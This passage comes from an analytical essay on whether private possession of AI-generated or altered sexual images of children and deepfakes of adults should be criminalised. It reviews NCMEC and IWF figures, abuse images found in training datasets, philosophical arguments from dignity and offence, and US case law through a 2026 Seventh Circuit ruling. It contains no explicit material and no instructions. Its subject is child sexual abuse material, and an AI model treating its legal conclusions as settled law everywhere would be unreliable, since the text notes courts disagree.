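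Most of the matches were not CSAM either. In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) wrote that human reviewers had found 99.60% of its 1,098,047 reports to be false positives, and that it had withdrawn them. The largest batch of reports to reach the tipline under the AI label thus came from an over-cautious scanner. NCMEC's total for 2025 is now more than 400,000.

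Of the remaining reports, more than 145,000 concern people who used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, and more than 30,000 concern attempts to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt. About 200,000 have some connection with AI that NCMEC cannot specify. Only about 7,000 concern users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM, the category closest to the conduct at issue here. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025.

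The IWF, by contrast, counts the images and videos that its analysts assess after searching online or receiving a report. According to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the IWF found realistic AI-generated CSAM in 491 reports in 2025, containing 8,029 images and videos. It confirmed 311,610 reports of CSAM of all kinds that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The IWF calls the AI-generated share "comparatively small".

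Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, while still images seem to have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,500, if one subtracts the videos from the IWF's totals. Pandey (2026) reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that still images then reached 6,310 in the first half of 2026. The IWF warns that its totals vary with where its analysts look and what the public reports, so a change in one year may reflect how the material was found as much as how much of it exists.

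Neither organisation measures private possession. A company can report only what passes through its service, and the IWF's analysts can find only what somebody has put online. An image that someone makes on his own computer and never sends appears in neither count, and it takes up no investigator's time unless the police seize the computer for some other reason. They would then have to check whether the child is real, even if possessing a synthetic image were a crime, because a real child might need help.

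A ban on possession would help prosecutors more than investigators. The IWF describes a "deepfake defence", in which an offender claims that genuine evidence of abuse was AI-generated. If the law punished possession of real and AI-generated images alike, this claim would no longer help a defendant charged with possession. Georgia unsuccessfully made a similar argument about ease of proof in *Stanley*.

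### Training on images of real abuse

An AI-generated picture of an invented child may derive partly from pictures of real children. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, published David Thiel's examination of LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images that developers had used to train image generators. Thiel identified 3,226 entries as suspected CSAM, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the German non-profit that had compiled the list, withdrew it and in August 2024 released a new version with 2,236 links removed. This did not affect models already trained on the original list or copies that people had already downloaded.

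Other training data had the same problem as LAION's. Amazon flagged about a million items in public web data in 2025, of which human reviewers confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. The company says that, before training, it removed everything it had flagged. Across all companies, NCMEC's figures for 2025 include more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data. Companies collected this material by accident while gathering images on a huge scale. The IWF also reports that people deliberately adapt models using photographs of abuse, which is worse and ties the resulting images much more closely to particular victims.

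The first step in this argument is well supported, but the later ones are weaker. The suspected entries made up fewer than one in a million of those in LAION-5B, and it is hard to say how much they affected any given picture. A model's ability to produce an illegal image does not prove that its developer trained it on any. The person who possesses the picture also did not choose the training data and usually cannot find out what was in it, which is a problem for an offence that depends on what the accused knew. The argument would also apply equally to a landscape made by the same model, since it would have the same history.

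Supporters could reply that people who use such models encourage others to build them. This is the market claim applied to developers instead of abusers, and it would justify acting against the developers first. The remaining complaint is that using a record of a child's abuse wrongs that child again. This complaint concerns the child's dignity and does not depend on any further abuse.

### How the five claims rank

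The training claim has the strongest evidence that the harm happens at all, because several organisations have found and confirmed the images. The claim about investigators comes second. The sorting problem is well documented, but there are no figures on children whom the police reached late because of it. Grooming is third, with known cases but no good count. The claim about contact offences has far more research behind it than the others, but I expect a court would rank it fourth, because the studies closest to a test found new contact offences in well under 1% of image-only offenders. The market claim is last for synthetic images, although it would rank higher for photographs.

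The order nearly reverses if the harms are ranked by how much a private possessor could contribute to them. The model was trained before he had the image, and an image that stays on his computer rarely reaches an investigator. He might, however, go on to commit grooming or contact offences himself. A state defending a possession offence in case A therefore has to rely mainly on the two claims about the possessor's future conduct, for which the evidence is thinner or points the other way.

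## The argument from dignity, and the objection that it punishes thought

A state that cannot show what possessors will do next can argue instead that the image itself wrongs someone. Lawyers and philosophers often base this argument on dignity, by which they can mean two different claims. The personal claim is that using a real person's sexual likeness without consent wrongs that person. The group claim is that a sexual image can degrade a whole class of people, such as children or women, even if it depicts no member of the class. The personal claim applies only to cases B and C, so the dignity argument in A and D depends on the group claim.

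Critics give much the same reply to both, that someone who keeps an image and shows it to nobody has done little more than have a thought.

### What the image does to the person in it

Sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly show women. In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, the philosopher Claire Benn (2025) cites a 2019 report by the cybersecurity company Deeptrace, which reported that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99% of those used women's faces. In an article on the campaign to ban the making of deepfakes, the New Statesman (2025) quoted the British peer Charlotte Owen as saying that women "have lost the ability to choose who owns sexually explicit images of them".

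The American law professor Danielle Citron calls the interest at stake sexual privacy, meaning people's control over who sees their bodies and learns about their intimate lives. A sexual deepfake reveals nothing true, but in Citron's view it still takes over a person's sexual identity and exhibits a version she did not choose. The British law professors Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley prefer the term "image-based sexual abuse", which groups such images with voyeurism and the sharing of private sexual photographs. They see all of these as forms of sexual violence, so the lack of consent matters more than whether the picture is genuine. But they defined the abuse as creating or distributing an image, which does not cover someone who only keeps one.

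The older legal wrongs of defamation and invasion of privacy do not quite fit this complaint. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, so a caption admitting that the picture is fake can defeat the claim. Benn adds that an image of a child as a victim of abuse does not show the child as depraved or ridiculous, and that calling it defamatory comes close to blaming the victim. The maker may also have started from a public photograph and learned nothing private, so in her view the image only simulates an invasion of privacy. Moosavian (2026), in *Saving 'Souls'*, disagrees about the law, at least in England, where she thinks judges could extend the protection of private information to false depictions.

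Benn's own explanation rests on consent. A couple who agree to have sex have not agreed to let anyone film them, which is why a hidden camera in a rented flat wrongs them. Making a sexual image of someone therefore needs its own consent. She argues that this is also true when the image is made from an innocent photograph. The result is still an image of that person, since it looks like her and derives from a photograph for which she was physically present. Children cannot consent, so an altered image always wrongs the child it depicts.

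The second of these connections makes it hard to say where case A ends. If any link to a photograph were enough, however weak, everyone whose photographs had trained a generator could object to every sexual image it produced, and the personal claim would cover all four cases. Benn accepts that the link can become too weak, for instance when a single pixel from someone's photograph sets the skin colour in a new picture, but she does not say at what point this happens.

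Sobel (2026) argues in *A Real Account of Deep Fakes* that American deepfake laws really forbid certain outrageous depictions as such. Legislators wrote these laws in the language of deception, with phrases such as "digital forgeries", yet the typical law also covers images that no reasonable person would mistake for a recording. Sobel thinks the laws are right to forbid these depictions because the images do harm whether or not anyone believes them. But this makes the laws resemble bans on flag burning, which American courts view with suspicion.

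A photograph records an event, whereas a deepfake only depicts one, so in Sobel's view the reasons for suppressing records don't automatically justify suppressing depictions. Jacob Noti-Victor, who reviewed an earlier draft for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, singled out Sobel's comparison with written sexual fantasies about real people. Such a story also describes an identifiable person, records nothing and can be just as offensive, but American courts generally won't let the state punish someone for writing it. Defenders of deepfake laws therefore have to explain why a realistic picture should be treated differently from a written story.

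### Whether keeping an image continues the wrong

These writers mainly discuss people who make or share images. Suzanne Ost, a law professor at Lancaster University, considered possessors directly in *Criminalising Fabricated Images of Child Pornography* (2010). She argued that an image of a real, recognisable child can harm the child if the child finds out about it and suffers, or if people who know the child see it and think differently of her. The possessor does not directly cause either harm, so his contribution is more remote, though he may be "underwriting" what the maker did. Ost still accepted a possession offence for such images, but she found the argument weaker against possessors than against makers and distributors.

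The argument from control is better. If the wrong is that a stranger decides what happens to someone's sexual likeness, it continues for as long as a stranger has the image, much as a man who knowingly keeps a stolen bicycle continues to deprive its owner. The comparison is imperfect because the woman in a deepfake never had the picture and would want it destroyed, not returned. Still, on this argument the possessor does wrong by refusing to delete the file, regardless of what he thinks while he looks at it.

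For the same reason, the control argument gives little support to an access offence. Someone who looks once and saves nothing has nothing to delete. To condemn him, one has to say that looking is itself a sexual use of the person depicted and so needs her consent. But then it is hard to explain why looking at her ordinary holiday photographs with the same thoughts does not also need her consent.

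### How a private image differs from a private fantasy

In 2020, the philosopher Carl Öhman turned this difficulty into what he called the "pervert's dilemma". Most people think it is wrong to make a sexual deepfake of someone without consent, but not normally wrong to have a sexual fantasy about someone without consent. Öhman imagined a deepfake that nobody could share and that the person depicted could never find out about, so it could not hurt her feelings or her reputation. Like a fantasy, it would be only a picture derived from public information about how she looks. Either the secret deepfake is permissible, then, or the fantasy is not, and neither answer seems right.

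Öhman was writing about people who make deepfakes, but his dilemma is even more awkward for possession offences, because someone who keeps a deepfake made by another person has done less than its maker. The dilemma also has a constitutional counterpart in the freedom of mind that the Supreme Court protected in *Stanley*.

The most practical reply is that any deepfake can be shared. A hacker can steal the file, a flatmate can come across it, or its owner can send it out in anger after a quarrel, none of which can happen to a fantasy. Ost made a similar point about altered images of children. There is always some chance that a person who knows the child will see the picture, and even a small chance of a very great harm can be reason enough to legislate.

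Öhman would answer that leakage is not what bothers people, since they still disapprove when he stipulates that the image cannot leak. That matters less to a legislator than to a philosopher, because a law has to deal with ordinary phones and computers. Ashworth's objection to risk-based offences is more serious. The possessor can still decide not to share the image, and a law against sharing already gives him a reason not to. That leaves theft and accidental disclosure as the main risks that could justify punishing possession, and a diary of sexual fantasies about a colleague can leak in the same ways.

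Realism helps to distinguish the deepfake from the diary. The diary reveals what its author imagined, whereas the deepfake seems to show the colleague herself, and that impression may persist even after the viewer learns that the picture is fake. A leaked deepfake is therefore worse than a leaked story. But realism adds little to the case against a possessor who knows the image is fake and shows it to nobody. Öhman also imagined a man who draws highly realistic sexual pictures of women he has seen that day, perhaps destroying them afterwards. He wondered whether this was immoral or just "creepy", and few people would want the police involved.

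The remaining reply is that the person depicted loses something even if the image never leaks. De Ruiter (2021) argues that a person's image and voice are so closely tied to identity that protection against the manipulation of hyper-realistic versions of them should be a fundamental moral right. On this view the victim is wronged even if she never finds out, just as a woman is wronged when a voyeur films her in the shower without her ever knowing. The voyeur sees her actual body, which the possessor of a deepfake does not. But unlike someone who only fantasizes, the possessor has an image that bears her likeness and that other people could see. If the law makes him delete it, he remains free to imagine whatever he likes. That is the best answer to the charge of punishing thought, but it works only if the image depicts a real person.

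Öhman accepted that a single secret deepfake, considered alone, is no worse than a fantasy, but he condemned the practice as a whole. He argued that deepfakes collectively help to reduce women to sexual objects, whereas sexual fantasy in general does not depend on inequality between the sexes. He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Corvino, in which a university fraternity paid black students to pose as slaves at a ball. The students had agreed, but most people on campus still thought the event showed a grave failure to take slavery seriously.

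This may be right as ethics, but it is a poor basis for a conviction. Öhman compared the practice to a heap of sand, which is still a heap after someone removes a grain, but a criminal court has to judge one person's conduct. Legislators do punish small contributions to a collective harm, such as one driver's exhaust fumes, but those fumes enter the air that everyone breathes. An image that nobody else sees has no such obvious effect on how a society regards women. Öhman's solution also no longer concerns the woman in the picture. He thought it worse to make a deepfake of a famous actress than of a former president, because of what each stands for, which makes his solution a version of the group claim.

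### Degrading people whom the image does not show

In *Virtual child pornography* (2002), the philosopher Neil Levy reviewed the evidence that wholly synthetic CSAM harms real children and found it inconclusive at best. He nonetheless argued that sexual images of children necessarily make an imbalance of power sexually exciting, and that in a sexist society this contributes to the subordination of women. His argument does not depend on any viewer going on to abuse a child. One objection, which Benn attributes to the philosopher Stephanie Patridge, is that it explains the wrong to children only indirectly. It seems strange to say that a sexual image of a child is wrong because of what it does to women.

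Levy's argument belongs to a feminist tradition that mostly concerns pornography of adults. According to Evans's (2009) review of Rae Langton's essay collection *Sexual Solipsism*, Langton treats pornography as a "speech act", an utterance that also performs an action, as a judge's verdict does. In her view, pornography silences and subordinates women. The philosopher A. W. Eaton focuses more on the audience. According to a summary by the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, she argues that people acquire erotic tastes through repetition, and that mainstream pornography trains them to find female subordination exciting.

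Langton's theory seems to apply to publishers rather than possessors, because a speech act seems to need a speaker, and someone who keeps a picture to himself is not speaking to anyone. Eaton's theory applies to viewers, because the images shape their taste. But the state then has to justify punishing a man for shaping his own taste. If the reason is that he may later mistreat someone, the argument is about harm again, and the evidence on viewers and contact offences becomes relevant, whereas if the reason is that such a taste is bad to have, the state is punishing him for his character.

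Ost thought that people who make or distribute fabricated images of children promote the idea that children are sexual objects, and that this justified punishing them even when the child does not exist. She was not persuaded that it justified punishing possessors, who do not spread the idea. She acknowledged that some liberals might accept a possession offence so that the culture does not appear to approve of abuse, among them followers of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who put concern for others at the centre of their ethics. The British government similarly argued that banning possession would establish clearly that such behaviour is unacceptable. A ban on distribution would also make that clear, with less intrusion on privacy.

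### Harm, offence or immorality

Ost was writing about an offence that Parliament created in 2009 for possessing non-photographic sexual images of children, including imaginary children. Ministers said it would protect children, though they admitted in their consultation paper that they knew of no specific research linking such images to offences against children. The statute covered images that were "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character", which seems to be a moral objection. Ost therefore asked whether each possible justification, based on either harm or morality, applied to someone who merely possessed an image.

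For offence, she drew on the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought the state may sometimes punish conduct that seriously offends people without harming them. Legislators have to weigh how serious the offence is against how reasonable the conduct is, including its importance to the person doing it. Feinberg recognised a category of "profound offence", in which the mere idea of the conduct disturbs people, even if it happens in private, because they believe it is wrong. Sexual images of children clearly fall into this category. If someone put one on a billboard, the offence principle would easily justify a prosecution.

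Someone who only possesses such images does not display them, so other people are offended only by knowing that someone has them. Feinberg called this the problem of "bare knowledge". He thought such offense was not normally enough to justify a ban, because it comes from a violation of people's principles and not of their own rights. This distinction partly answers Sobel's worry about laws against outrage. A woman who discovers that a colleague keeps a sexual deepfake of her is offended on her own behalf, which is a much better reason for the law to intervene than a stranger's disgust.

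Another possible reason is that the images corrupt the possessor. Feinberg called this kind of reason moralistic paternalism, since the state would be improving a man's character for his own good, whatever he thought of the improvement. Ost found it especially odd when the possessor had made the image himself, because his thoughts must already have been corrupt before he made it. (English judges have held that obscenity law also protects the "less innocent" from further corruption, so the argument is not hopeless as a matter of law.)

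That leaves legal moralism, the view that the state may punish immoral conduct even if it neither harms nor offends anyone. It is the simplest justification for punishing possession in case A, and probably the one most people would give if pressed. They think it is vile to enjoy depictions of child abuse, real or not, and they don't think a crime needs a victim. The English judge Patrick Devlin defended legal moralism in a debate with the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, arguing that a society may protect the shared morals that hold it together.

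Devlin was responding to a proposal to legalise private homosexual acts, and his opponents often cite that history to show that a majority can be just as certain and disgusted when it is wrong as when it is right. A moralist can reply that the mistake then was about what is immoral, and that nobody is making a similar mistake about child abuse. That is a fair reply about abuse, but the possessor in case A has abused no one, and the moralist is condemning his enjoyment. The moralist thus concedes much of the critics' charge that the law punishes thought. The moralist and the liberal still disagree about whether a state may punish someone for that enjoyment.

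The Australian legal scholar Hadeel Al-Alosi argues that offence and legal moralism are a stronger basis than harm for banning possession of fictional sexual material about children, though this basis has problems. Even so, *Criminalising fictional child abuse material* (2017), an article in Australia's *Criminal Law Journal*, concluded that if the aim was to prevent harm to real children, Australia went too far by punishing people for keeping private works of their own imagination.

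### Possession in the four cases

The personal claim is strongest in case B. A child cannot consent, so a possessor who recognises that the image shows a real child has no innocent explanation for wanting to keep it, and a ban does not restrict what he imagines. *The First Amendment and Child Exploitation* (Jason, 2025), a student article in an American law review, proposes a human-dignity approach to altered images.

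In case C the wrong is similar, but consent becomes a question of fact. Adults can agree to appear in sexual images, including generated ones, and someone who comes across a realistic video may take it for an ordinary film with willing performers. A fair possession offence would therefore require proof that the accused knew the person depicted had not consented, or at least ignored an obvious risk that they had not. That is much easier to prove against a man who made a deepfake of his colleague than against someone who downloaded a video of a stranger.

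The personal claim has an indirect use in case A, because a collector often cannot tell whether the child in an image is real. Ost proposed keeping the 2009 possession offence but acquitting anyone who could prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the image was completely fabricated. She admitted that this would be difficult for people who had not made the image themselves, but thought it fair because someone who takes such images from the internet without knowing their source accepts the risk that a real child is in them. On this approach, the collector's fault is his indifference to a possible victim, and the state need not mention his thoughts. The argument does not work against a man who generated the image himself and knows that it depicts no one. Only the group claim and legal moralism remain against him, and neither gives a convincing reason, apart from his character or his future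 conduct, to punish him for possession.

Surprisingly, Feinberg's principles support a ban more strongly in case D than in case A in one respect. He made an exception to his view of bare knowledge for members of an insulted group, and his examples were racist mockery and the private viewing of abusive pornography. A woman who knows that men enjoy images of women being degraded may feel insulted herself, as a woman. Young children know nothing about the images in case A, so those images mostly offend adults on children's behalf, though Ost noted a possible exception for adults who were abused in this way as children. But Feinberg's exception would cover only degrading images, and would apply equally to films with consenting actors. A state that relied on it could not single out software, and would have to ban the possession of a good deal of pornography that is now legal. Britain took a limited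 step in that direction in 2008, when Parliament made it an offence to possess "extreme" pornography, including realistic depictions of life-threatening acts between adults.

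## Why the US Constitution protects private possession of wholly synthetic images

In the United States, a state cannot punish someone for keeping an obscene film at home, but it can punish them for keeping a photograph of a child's abuse. A wholly synthetic image of a child may look exactly like such a photograph, but it is more like the film in that nobody abused a child to make it. Four Supreme Court decisions between 1969 and 2002 determine which similarity matters legally. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, applied them to a man accused of keeping AI-generated images at home and held that the government could not prosecute him for possessing them.

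### Obscenity at home

In *Stanley*, Georgia argued that its law could not infringe free speech because the Supreme Court had held in 1957 that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. Stanley did not dispute that his films were obscene. The Court replied that calling them obscene did not justify such a drastic invasion of his liberty, and that a state has "no business" telling a person what he may read or watch at home.

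The decision therefore protects the person at home without protecting the film. The Court confirmed in *United States v. Reidel* (1971), in a passage the Seventh Circuit quoted, that the right to have and view obscene material in private does not depend on whether the Constitution protects obscenity itself. The passage mentions viewing as well as having, so a ban on viewing obscene material at home would face the same objection as a ban on keeping it.

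All nine justices voted to reverse Stanley's conviction, but only six relied on this right. Justice Stewart and two colleagues would have reversed because the warrant covered gambling records and did not authorize the officers to seize films. Their approach would have made *Stanley* a minor ruling about searches.

### Why photographs of real children are different

The Court first considered sexual images of children in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), a case about selling them. New York had made it a crime to use a child under sixteen in a sexual performance, and Paul Ferber had sold two films of such performances to an undercover police officer. New York's highest court threw out the conviction, applying the ordinary obscenity test and objecting that the statute could also cover medical books and educational material.

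The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and treated sexual depictions of real children as a separate category, which a state may ban whether or not they are obscene. It gave five reasons, which the Seventh Circuit set out in detail. Protecting children from sexual exploitation is an objective of "surpassing importance". The images are a permanent record of the abuse, and circulating them adds to the harm. Sales give producers a motive to abuse more children. The material has little or no value. The Court had already recognised other categories of unprotected speech.

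The most important reasons concern the child in front of the camera. The Court even suggested that a young-looking adult could play the part if science or art required such a scene. Twenty years later it relied on this suggestion, treating a depiction made without a child as the lawful alternative.

In 1990, *Osborne* extended this reasoning from sale to possession at home. The justices called the difference from *Stanley* "obvious", since Ohio was protecting the children in the pictures rather than the viewer's mind. The Court left *Stanley* in place and made an exception to protect those children, so the next dispute was likely to be about images to which that reason did not apply.

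### The four arguments the Court rejected in 2002

The dispute in *Ashcroft* arose from the 1996 statute, which extended the federal ban on child pornography to images that only appeared to show a minor. According to the O'Connor Institute's summary of the case, the challengers included a trade association, the publisher of a book advocating nudism and a painter of nudes. Congress had not limited the ban to obscene images, so the statute could cover a picture in a psychology manual or a film of *Romeo and Juliet*, and the government could not defend it as a ban on obscenity.

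The government relied on *Ferber* and *Osborne* instead, but the Supreme Court held that neither applied. *Ferber* had allowed a ban because of how producers made the material, not because of what it showed. The Court wrote that a synthetic image "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". *Osborne* likewise rested on concern for the children in the photographs. That left four arguments that did not depend on a child having taken part, and the Seventh Circuit later considered each of them.

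The government argued that abusers could use synthetic images to seduce children. The Court answered that the state cannot ban speech fit for adults just because it might reach children. It also found that a ban meant to prevent seduction was not narrowly drawn, since abusers can misuse many innocent things and the state can punish the misuse.

The government argued that the images whet paedophiles' appetites and encourage them to abuse children. The Court accepted that this might happen but thought the connection too remote. It held that the government cannot ban speech merely because it tends to encourage crime, and would need a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between the images and the abuse. This is the least final of the Court's four answers because it left room for better evidence.

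The government argued that it could not eliminate the market for real images without also banning synthetic ones. The Court found this implausible, reasoning that if buyers could not tell the two apart, producers would have reason to switch to synthetic images, since few would risk prison by abusing a child when they could make the images with a computer.

Lastly, the government argued that synthetic images made it hard to prove that a photograph showed a real child. The Court replied that the state may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech, and that speech does not lose its protection because it resembles unlawful speech.

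The 1996 statute let some defendants escape conviction by proving that they had used only adults to make the images. The Court doubted that the state could make a speaker prove his speech lawful, but did not decide the point because the defence did not cover people charged with possession. A statute with a broader defence, like the one Ost proposed for England, would raise the question again.

### Obscene images of children who do not exist

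Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. One provision, now in the U.S. Code as *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children* (section 1466A), makes it a crime to knowingly possess an obscene "visual depiction of any kind" that shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct. It covers drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings as well as computer-generated pictures, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the minor exists. Producing, distributing or receiving such depictions, or possessing them in order to distribute them, is a related offence with heavier penalties.

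Congress avoided the main defect of the 1996 statute by requiring obscenity, since a serious work such as a psychology manual is not obscene. However, each offence also has a version that does not require obscenity. It covers graphic depictions of certain sexual acts by someone who "is, or appears to be" a minor, if the depiction lacks serious value. This version adds only one of *Miller*'s three conditions to the wording that the Court struck down in 2002, so it is much easier to challenge.

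Section 1466A treats possessors of drawings and synthetic images almost as severely as possessors of photographs. Its penalties come from section 2252A, under which a possessor with certain previous convictions faces between ten and twenty years in prison. It also offers the same defence to people who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them. But unlike the laws on photographs, section 1466A contains no access offence, so someone who views an obscene synthetic image can be guilty under it only if he also possesses the image or tries to.

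As written, the statute covers case A whenever the image is obscene. It does not mention *Stanley*, and an obscenity requirement does not remove the conflict with that case, because Stanley's films were obscene too. *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography*, a 2024 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, made this objection to the bill. The drafters had added the *Miller* conditions to protect lawful images, but this limited the possession offence to obscene material, which people have a right to keep at home.

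### The charges against Anderegg

In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what seemed to be AI-generated CSAM to a minor's account. Investigators traced the user's account to Steven Anderegg and searched his home and devices. They found more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of which depicted child sexual abuse, according to a court filing reported by The Independent. A grand jury charged Anderegg under section 1466A with producing obscene depictions of minors (Count 1), distributing them (Count 2), transferring them to a minor under sixteen (Count 3) and possessing them (Count 4).

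Anderegg asked the trial court to dismiss Count 4 because of *Stanley*, and Chief Judge James Peterson agreed. The government appealed before any trial, so the appeals judges had to assume that its allegations were true. At the hearing, the government conceded that the images didn't depict an actual child and couldn't be linked to one, and that on Count 4 it would rely only on his having had the images at home. These concessions left the judges with a legal question and no factual dispute, and probably made the case harder for the government than one about images of unknown origin.

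No Supreme Court decision had covered an image that is obscene, shows no real child and stays at home.

| | Obscene | Not obscene |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a real child | The state may punish possession at home (*Osborne*) | The state may punish possession at home (*Osborne*) |
| Shows no real child | The state may punish sale and transport; possession at home was the question in *Anderegg* | The Constitution protects the image, at home and elsewhere (*Ashcroft*) |

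The judges first asked whether *Stanley* would protect Anderegg if obscene synthetic images were like any other obscenity. They then asked whether the government had compelling reasons, like those in *Osborne*, for treating these images differently.

### Two ways around *Stanley*

The government first tried to distinguish *Stanley* by pointing to interstate commerce. Section 1466A applies only if the images, or the materials used to produce them, are connected with interstate or foreign commerce. Prosecutors planned to prove that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded the image generator from the internet. They argued that the charge therefore punished his use of commerce and not just his possession.

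The argument had some basis in the case law. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, summarises the law as letting the state forbid people to transport obscene material even for their own private use. But the Seventh Circuit noted that in each case that narrowed *Stanley*, somebody had imported, transported or distributed the material rather than only possessing it at home. Stanley's reels of film had almost certainly crossed a state line too, and this made no difference to the 1969 decision.

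The judges added that the commerce requirement probably has nothing to do with what makes the conduct wrong. Congress has no general power to punish crime, so it ties most federal offences to a power it does have, such as regulating commerce. If this formal link were enough to defeat *Stanley*, federal prosecutors could almost always defeat it, because almost every camera or computer contains something from another state or country.

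The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene depictions of adults. It cited *United States v. Williams*, in which the Supreme Court wrote in 2008 that the state may not criminalize "the mere possession of obscene material involving adults". The Seventh Circuit thought this read too much into the words "involving adults". The Supreme Court had been contrasting the obscenity in *Stanley* with the photographs of real children in *Osborne*, so it had no reason to discuss obscene images of imaginary children. *Stanley* itself had protected the films because they were kept in a private home, regardless of what they showed.

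That reading of *Stanley* is fair but not conclusive. *Stanley* was decided in 1969, and the Court recognised sexual images of children as a separate category only later, in *Ferber*. A judge who was free to start again could reasonably say that *Stanley* never considered them. The government's difficulty is that, since *Ferber*, the separate category has depended on the involvement of a real child.

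### Four justifications, a second time

The Seventh Circuit then considered whether the government had a compelling reason of the kind that *Stanley* had allowed for and *Osborne* had found. The government offered four justifications, arguing that it too was protecting real children. The court found that the Supreme Court had already rejected all four in 2002.

The judges agreed that abusers use obscene images to groom children, and that realistic images may be more dangerous than the cartoons and video games the Court had in mind in 2002. They still thought they could not ignore the Court's answer on grooming.

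The government's claim that the images normalize abuse could have succeeded with the right evidence, since the Court had asked for a stronger connection between images and abuse, but the government offered no new evidence. The judges compared a passage from its 2001 brief in *Ashcroft* with one from its 2025 brief and found the same argument in similar words. They also looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

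They repeated the Court's answer about the market for real images, which was that producers would switch to synthetic ones. The government could perhaps have argued that producers have had several years to switch and mostly have not. That would have weakened the Court's answer but would not have shown that people who keep synthetic images add to the demand for real ones.

The last justification was that it is difficult to prove a child is real and that investigators may waste time on children who do not exist. The judges held that the argument about proof was the same one that failed in 2002. A ban on possession would do little to reduce the wasted time. Pfefferkorn pointed out in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that platforms that must report CSAM are unlikely to make the distinctions a court has to make, and will report both images of real children and wholly synthetic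 ones.

The government's best reply was that the two statutes differ. In 2002 the Court was protecting speech that adults could lawfully sell, and some of its answers depended on this. "Speech fit for adults" describes obscenity poorly, and a ban on obscene images doesn't suppress lawful speech in the ordinary sense, because nobody has a right to distribute them. The government pointed out that section 1466A(b)(1) covers only obscene material, but the judges quickly moved on to observe that the government's justifications were the same ones offered in 2002.

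*Stanley* fills most of this gap, because it concerned obscene films and rejected Georgia's similar arguments about sexual crime and law enforcement. The Court also said that public distribution of obscene material creates a danger that it will reach children, which was not present when a man kept it at home. Of the four arguments, only the market argument has no counterpart in *Stanley*, and it is the weakest of them when the possessor made the images himself. The Seventh Circuit could therefore have reached the same result while relying less on *Ashcroft*.

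### What the ruling leaves open

Because this was an as-applied challenge, the judges decided only whether the government could punish Anderegg for what it said he had done. Section 1466A remains in force. The government can still try Anderegg for production, distribution and transfer, and can still prosecute other people for possession if their circumstances differ. The decision binds federal trial courts in only three states.

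The challenge's success is a little odd, because the government's main fear was that men who keep such images will use them to groom children, and it accused Anderegg of sending some to a minor. But Counts 2 and 3 cover that alleged act. If the judges had also considered it on Count 4, the possession charge, the government could have punished him for possession because he had distributed, and his right to possess images at home would have depended on the outcome of a different charge.

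Other facts could change the answer. The right in *Stanley* is limited to the home, and the opinion does not address images on a phone carried outside the home or on a company's server. It also does not settle what happens when nobody knows whether the child is real. Section 1466A does not require prosecutors to prove that the child exists, so a jury could convict without considering the question, even though the defendant's constitutional right depends on the answer. The government's concession in *Anderegg* removed this problem. Without such a concession, a court will have to decide who must prove whether the child is real. That decision may matter more in practice than anything in the opinion, because a collector who downloaded his images probably can't show where they came from.

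A federal court in Ohio had already reached a different conclusion about possession. Cody Prater argued before his trial that the First Amendment protected him, but the judge ruled that it does not protect possessing or receiving obscene AI-generated depictions of child sexual abuse, according to the Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*. In February 2026 a jury convicted him of receiving and possessing both real and AI-generated material. One of the officials quoted in the announcement said there was "no distinction under the law" between the two, but six months later the Seventh Circuit applied such a distinction.

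*Prater* and *Anderegg* are not the kind of conflict that usually brings a case before the Supreme Court, because a trial judge made one of the rulings. Ohio is also in a different federal circuit, so its judges do not have to follow the Seventh Circuit.

In Case D, *Stanley* directly protects a person who keeps an obscene synthetic image of adults at home, and the First Amendment protects the image itself if it is not obscene. No one has offered a justification for a possession offence here that is nearly as strong as those in *Osborne*.

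### The judges' request for guidance

Judge John Lee wrote the court's opinion, in which the panel admitted to "some misgivings" about applying *Ashcroft* to modern image generators. He also wrote a concurrence, which Judge Joshua Kolar joined but Judge Doris Pryor did not. In it, Lee asked the Supreme Court for further guidance on synthetic CSAM if a suitable case arises, and gave two main reasons why the answer might now be different.

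The first was a warning from Justice Thomas in 2002, when he agreed with the result in *Ashcroft* but not with all of the reasoning. He thought that technology might one day make it impossible to enforce the law against real CSAM, because the government could not prove that an image showed a real child. If that happened, he wrote, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating "some narrow category" of lawful speech to enforce the law. Justice O'Connor, who dissented in part, expected the same difficulty. Judge Lee observed that, according to some experts, that day may have arrived, and cited NCMEC on the burden that AI-generated images place on investigators.

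Thomas's condition was stricter than this. He was not persuaded in 2002 because the government could show only that defendants had claimed their images were computer-generated, and could not name one whom a court had acquitted on that ground. The equivalent evidence today would be cases that prosecutors lost or dropped because they couldn't prove that a child was real, not evidence of a burden on investigators. The Prater verdict suggests that prosecutors can still persuade a jury, but it is only one case, and some children will be much harder to identify than others.

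The other reason was that developers had trained image generators on photographs of real abuse. The government had not made this argument. Citing Sobel on the images found in a major training dataset, Judge Lee suggested that a market for AI-generated images might affect demand for the real images that models can train on. That argument would resemble the one in *Osborne*, and *Ashcroft* would not settle it, because nobody in 2002 was making synthetic images from a large collection of photographs.

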